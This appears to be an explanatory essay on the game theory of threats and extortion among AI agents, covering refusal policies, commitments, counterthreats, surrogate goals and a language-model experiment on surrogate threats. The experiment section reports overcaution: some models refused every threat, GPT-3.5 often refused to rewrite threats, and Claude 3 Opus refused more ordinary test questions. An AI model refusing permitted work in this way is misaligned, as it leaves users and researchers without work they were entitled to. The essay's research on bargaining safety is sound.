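If the threatener in the running example has bound itself to punish any refusal, it gets 5 when the target complies and -2 when the target refuses. By the earlier calculation, its expected payoff from a threat is positive as long as more than 2 in 7 targets (28.6 per cent) comply. At the 41.4 per cent success rate in Sechser's collection, it would average about 0.9 per threat.

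Refusal deters a threatener only if it knows how often targets refuse and would lose by punishing them. A threatener that would gain by punishing will do so however many targets refuse. A bluffer that never punishes loses nothing when a target refuses, so it may also keep making threats, but it does no damage to targets that ignore them.

The break-even point depends heavily on what the punishment does to the threatener.

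| Threatener's loss from punishing | Threats pay if they succeed more than | Share of targets that must refuse to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% of the time | 98% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 2.4% |

Since the payoffs are invented, 28.6 per cent is not an estimate for real threats. Sechser's rate also covers only the threats that governments chose to make, so it can't show how many they would make if targets became more stubborn.

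In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing large-scale suffering, lists the same ratio of gain to loss as his first condition for successful extortion. His other conditions are that the target has little to gain and much to lose by refusing, and that the punishment hurts the target much more than the threatener.

A high refusal rate also protects some targets more than others. Suppose half of all targets refuse and the threatener can't tell which ones. It still earns an average of 1.5 per threat, so it keeps making them, and each target that refuses loses 10 while each one that complies loses only 3. If the share of refusers rises above 71.4 per cent, the threats stop, which also protects the targets that would have complied. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues more generally that measures against extortion are a public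 good, so each agent is tempted to leave the work to others. A threatener that can recognise refusers will leave them alone even if they are rare. For a single agent, being recognisable as a refuser therefore matters more than how often other targets refuse.

Baumann's example of a refusal policy is a government that won't pay ransoms to terrorists. He says the major Western powers agreed in the G8 not to pay, but that only the United States and Britain have kept the agreement. He thinks refusal is the better policy for the United States because paying would damage its prestige and invite more kidnappings, not because refusal is right in principle. Other governments may care less about prestige, which might explain why they pay.

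### Which reasons for refusing carry over

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) expects that advanced AI systems may be able to inspect one another's workings, modify themselves and build elaborate commitment devices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps agents both to cooperate and to threaten. Both works discuss these abilities in general terms, and neither reports what they mean for each of the reasons that states have had for refusing threats, so those implications are inferences.

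States sometimes refuse threats because they expect the threatener to back down. If a target could read the threatener's program and see that it had no way to back down, it would lose that reason to refuse. A calculating target would put the chance of punishment far above its critical risk of 30 per cent and give in. Threats between such agents might then succeed more often than threats between states.

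However, reading an agent's code may not be enough to know what it will do. Clifton imagines two robots that have to press a button. Each can read the other's code, but neither can be sure that the other will press the button its code selects. Hammond and colleagues add that this kind of mutual transparency has yet to find practical applications.

The target could also use the same technology to prove that it will refuse. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and make no threat, or the target might foresee certain punishment and give in. He sees no obvious reason to expect one outcome over the other. Being the better predictor may even be a disadvantage, because the other agent can commit itself and rely on the better predictor to notice the commitment.

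Both sides may also bind themselves before either notices that the other has done so, which is the worst outcome for both. A newer agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar danger in bargaining, where two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other's proved incompatible, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

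If a refusal policy makes an exception for threats that are certain to be carried out, it gives threateners a reason to make their threats certain. Baumann notes that under some theories of rational choice, an agent should ignore evidence that makes a threat more credible, for roughly this reason. But if a threat arrives anyway, the agent is in the same position as Parfit's threat-ignorer. Being software may make it easier for the agent to keep to its policy at that point, but that doesn't settle whether keeping to it is rational.

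States also refuse when they doubt that compliance will save them. This reason would weaken too if threateners could commit more credibly to keeping their promises. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and Hammond and colleagues point out that it would work better if the hacker could credibly commit to restoring the files. They also note that an AI system might be able to commit itself to erasing private information, whereas people can't forget at will. Such a blackmailer could prove that it would not use the same secret again. A target with less reason to doubt the promise would give in even if punishment for refusing were less likely.

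Of the reasons for refusing threats, the fear of further demands probably applies best to AI agents. A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and if one copy gives in, a threatener learns how the others are likely to respond. Suppose the threatener will make the same demand of every copy in turn unless the first one refuses and takes the punishment. Each copy that gives in loses 3, while a first copy that refuses loses 10 and ends the demands.

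| Number of copies | Total loss if they all give in | Total loss if the first refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 |

The company should therefore want its agents to refuse once it has four copies. But refusing works only if the threatener knows that the copies share a policy and the copies follow it consistently. Jensen and colleagues repeated the same questions to language models and found that the models were often inconsistent. If a model refused 70 per cent of the time, a threatener in the running example would still earn 0.1 per threat on average, and it could keep trying different copies or different wording.

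To build a reputation for refusing threats, an agent also has to be recognizable to others. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that others can keep track of their conduct. They note that an agent could also use an identifier to build a reputation for carrying out threats, but think this may be less attractive because the agent would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and escape later punishment.

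Similarity between agents might also discourage threats. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does. Baumann suggests that such an agent might refrain from extortion because deciding to extort would make others more likely to extort it. This protects a target only if the threatener reasons this way and is similar enough to the target.

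It is harder to predict whether AI agents will have anything like anger. Clifton notes that AI systems lack the signs of anger that evolution gave people, so they can't use those signs to make a commitment believable. They might still acquire something like the human habit of rejecting unfair offers, either from training alongside other agents or because people supervise their decisions. Hammond and colleagues propose reducing vengefulness by changing the human data or the training process. That could prevent some conflicts, but if Frank is right that a hot temper deters thieves, it could also make an agent safer to threaten unless something else deterred threats instead.

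Payne's simulated crises don't show the net effect of these differences, because the rules gave the models so little reason to back down. If AI agents weigh consequences and can verify one another's commitments, they may well give in to threats more often than states do, unless someone deliberately gives them a policy of refusing.

Ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets may be better sources of evidence than threats between states, because they involve many similar demands and threateners who move from one target to the next. Clifton recommends studying all three, though it is unclear how much they would reveal about advanced AI systems.

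### When punishment is cheap

A refusal policy deters least when the threatener loses almost nothing by punishing. Hammond and colleagues warn that better tools for cyberattack, without equally good defences, could reduce the resources that coercion takes and make it more widespread and harder to detect. By the break-even calculation, a threatener that loses only 0.1 by punishing still gains overall when 97 per cent of its targets refuse.

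A counterthreat can make punishment expensive again. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. If she has committed to pressing it if he refuses, the threat pays whenever Bob is more than one-third likely to give in. Now suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat would then cost her $2,500 in total, and the threat pays only if Bob is more than 71 per cent likely to give in.

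Bob's counterthreat must also be credible, and it would raise his own loss from $10,000 to $11,000 if Alice went ahead. Baumann also warns that preparing counterthreats can look like preparing to threaten others and may escalate a dispute. Counterthreats are of little use against an attacker the target can't identify.

### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent can't refuse threats unless it can recognise them. Baumann points out that extortion and trade have the same basic payoffs, because in both cases two parties bargain over how much one will give up to avoid an outcome that is bad for both. To tell them apart, the agent needs a baseline, meaning some idea of what the other party would otherwise have done.

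Suppose an AI agent buys computing power for a company, and the supplier says it will end the contract unless the agent accepts a higher price. Each cell gives the supplier's payoff first, then the company's.

| | Compared with the current contract | Compared with having no contract |
|---|---|---|
| The old price continues | 0, 0 | 2, 10 |
| The agent accepts the higher price | 5, -3 | 7, 7 |
| The supplier ends the contract | -2, -10 | 0, 0 |

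The first column has the same numbers as the running example, so an agent that takes the current contract as its baseline sees a threat. If it refuses, its company may lose a service that would have been worth 7 even at the new price. An agent whose baseline is having no contract sees an ordinary offer.

Baumann suggests the baseline could be what each party would do if it were only maximising its own utility. But the supplier would rather keep the contract at the old price than lose it, so its demand counts as extortion under this definition. Most strike threats would also count, since strikers lose their wages. A policy built on this definition would turn much ordinary bargaining into conflict. Baumann himself calls the idea of a default option vague.

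He also gives the example of a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. Such a law technically extorts an egoist who would otherwise walk past, but most people have reason to support it because they may need help themselves. An AI agent that refused every threat would presumably ignore fines as well.

An agent that refuses threats also has to distinguish them from fair warnings. If another agent warns that it will report a fraudulent payment, and would report it anyway, ignoring the warning deters nobody and gets the first agent punished every time. But a threatener can make a threat look like a warning by setting up the harm in advance and then offering to call it off. The agent therefore has to consider what the other party would have done if that party had known from the start that it would gain nothing.

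Two sides may not agree on whether a threat preserves the status quo or changes it. The United States and China disagreed about this in the 1950s when the United States made threats over Taiwan, and agents built by rival companies could disagree about it in a contract dispute. Clifton considers a compromise in which an agent commits to carrying out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular division of the prize. If both sides use the same formula to choose the division, they avoid a fight. If they use different formulas, or estimate the payoffs differently, they may still carry out their threats.

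### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make failed threats less harmful by giving the agent a surrogate goal. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes an agent that adopts an additional, "meaningless" goal in the hope that threats will target that goal instead of anything the agent originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it the following year.

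Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting Bob to leave the market. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

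Clifton works through the idea with payoffs very close to the running example. Carrying out the surrogate threat loses the threatener 1.9 rather than 2, so the threatener prefers it. In a footnote to the version published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton acknowledges that the payoff table in that paper assumes threats are credible. The next table here applies the idea to the running example. It assumes that the threatener always carries out a threat that fails, and that a target without a refusal policy gives in 41.4 per cent of the time, as states have done.

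| The target's policy | Target's average payoff | Threatener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No special policy | -7.10 | 0.90 |
| A surrogate goal, which the threatener targets | -1.24 | 0.96 |
| A surrogate goal, which the threatener ignores | -7.10 | 0.90 |
| Always refusing, and the threatener knows it | 0 | 0 |
| Always refusing, and the threatener doesn't know it | -10 | -2 |

Refusing is the target's best policy if the threatener knows about it and its worst if the threatener doesn't. A surrogate goal prevents most of the damage when it works and changes nothing when the threatener ignores it. But the target still gives in as often as before, and extortion becomes slightly more profitable. An agent could in principle combine the two policies. A threatener that knew about the surrogate goal but not that the agent would refuse would then burn its own money, and the agent would lose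 nothing instead of 10.

Surrogate goals and simulated wars are both examples of safe Pareto improvements, changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two countries are disputing territory worth 10, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 2 from the fighting itself. On average, a war is worth 4 to the first country and 2 to the second. If they agree to let a simulation decide who gets the territory, the averages rise to 6 and 4.

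The threatener has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. Clifton also worries that an agent might protect its surrogate goal with a second one, and that one with a third. Each new goal has to be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent might end up giving away much more. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

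People who no longer fear a threat may also tell their agents to bargain harder. Other agents would then have reason not to take part, according to the newer agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. An agent could solve this by making the same demands it would have made if the others had not taken part, but the others have to be able to verify this. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but fears that hasty commitments could rule them out. For example, if a developer forbade an AI system to change its values without human approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal when it was unable to reach anyone.

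### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn some of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

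In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues were unsure whether this was reasonable, but constant refusal made the test trivial, because a model that refuses everything already treats both threats alike. Other models gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions until the models gave in to some real threats and resisted pointless ones, so the final results don't show how often language models give in without those instructions.

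The simplest of the four methods was to explain surrogate goals in the model's instructions. Another was to fine-tune GPT-3.5, or train it further on examples, so that it answered surrogate threats as it had answered real ones. A third split the task into steps. The model checked for a surrogate threat, rewrote any it found as the equivalent real threat, and answered the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The last was the same except that it used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

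Fine-tuning came closest to making the two responses match, with the three-step method a close second. Simple instructions did much worse. The researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check that the models didn't start protecting the money in those cases too. The percentages below are rough conversions of their statistical estimates.

| Method | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
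|---|---|
| Three separate steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple instructions, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple instructions, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects because the model treats a situation normally unless it detects a surrogate threat. But GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite the threat so often that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Simple instructions made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but they did not have this effect on GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

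The scenarios were also simpler than most real disputes. Each surrogate threat had an obvious real equivalent, and the model could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer an attack with its own advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Threateners in the experiment couldn't choose which threat to make, so we can't tell from the results whether one would burn its own money instead of attacking the user. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.
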